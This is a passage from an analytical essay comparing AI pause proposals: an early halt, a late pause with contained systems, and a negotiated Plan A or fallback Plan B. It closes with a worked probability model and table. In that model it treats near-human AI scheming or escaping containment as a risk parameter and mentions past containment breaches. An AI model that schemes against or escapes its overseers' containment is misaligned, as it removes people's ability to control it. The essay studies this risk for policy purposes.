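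Soares hopes that trying Plan A could lead governments to Plan S, which he believes "has a shot", so he would count a failure of Plan A as useful if people noticed it in time. The authors could accept this too, since their plan allows the pause to go on indefinitely, but they expect more encouraging evidence than Soares does. They also disagree with him about whether people would act on a discouraging result. Soares has the stronger case on this point, because governments would have grown rich on AI by then and would want more of it.

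The camps have converged most on what to do first, since Lifland also wants an immediate pause, followed by negotiations. He would have the United States resume only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. The United States would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. The project calls this fallback Plan B. Soares and his colleagues would presumably object to it, but nobody would need it unless negotiations failed. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies before asking China to do the same, because China would take the request more seriously from a country that had already made a sacrifice.

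Amodei disagrees with both camps and opposes a general pause. He worries about authoritarian states, and he also cites AI's great benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland thinks Amodei believes good choices could make the risk very small with little international coordination. Lifland himself doubts the risk could get that low without a treaty.

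Lifland and Amodei do agree about much of the regulation. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies, and agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models. These measures would be useful under any of the plans, but if alignment needs years of work with AI at top-expert level, they can't provide that time.

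### An illustrative comparison

A small model makes it easier to see which disagreements matter. Let *a* be the chance that an early halt ends well, *b* the chance that a late pause ends well if people can contain its AI systems, and *q* the chance that they can't. Assume that a failure of containment always ends badly. The late pause then ends well with probability (1 − *q*) × *b*, and it is the better choice only if

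*q* < 1 − *a*/*b*.

The next table shows the limit on *q* for a few values. All of them are invented for illustration.

| Early halt ends well (*a*) | Late pause ends well if contained (*b*) | Late pause is better only if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Premise 1 of the objection, that systems near human level may scheme or escape, is a claim that *q* is large. Premises 2 to 4 together are a claim that *b* is small: alignment needs many years, AI can't safely replace those years of work, and a late pause will be short. The value of *a* depends on whether an early halt would last and whether the world would use the time well.

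With *a* at 0.35 and *b* at 0.6, someone who sees a 40% chance that containment fails would still narrowly prefer the late pause. If *b* falls to 0.4, a 13% chance of failure is enough to favour the early halt. So someone fairly hopeful about containment may still want to stop early because they doubt that AI will help enough with research or that the pause will last long enough. If *b* is no higher than *a*, the late pause can't be better even with perfect containment. Lifland forecasts that an early halt would break down first. This lowers *a*, so the limits in the table's last two rows are much higher.

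If Kokotajlo's 15% estimate covers every way in which Plan A could end badly, then (1 − *q*) × *b* is 0.85, and an early halt would need a better than 85% chance of ending well to beat Plan A. If the estimate assumes that the deal holds, the threshold is lower.

The model treats every failure of containment as fatal, but the breaches of 2026 were not. If 20% of such failures still ended well, the limits in the first two rows would rise from 0.42 to 0.625 and from 0.125 to 0.25. The model also treats all good outcomes as equally good and leaves out what people would gain or lose while they waited.

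It also leaves out politics. If governments were twice as likely to agree to a halt as to Plan A, campaigning for a halt could make sense even for someone who thought Plan A was the better plan. Plan A could also turn into an early halt if dangerous behaviour appeared halfway up the climb and governments stopped there, as Soares hopes they might. The world would then have stronger AI than if they had stopped at the start.
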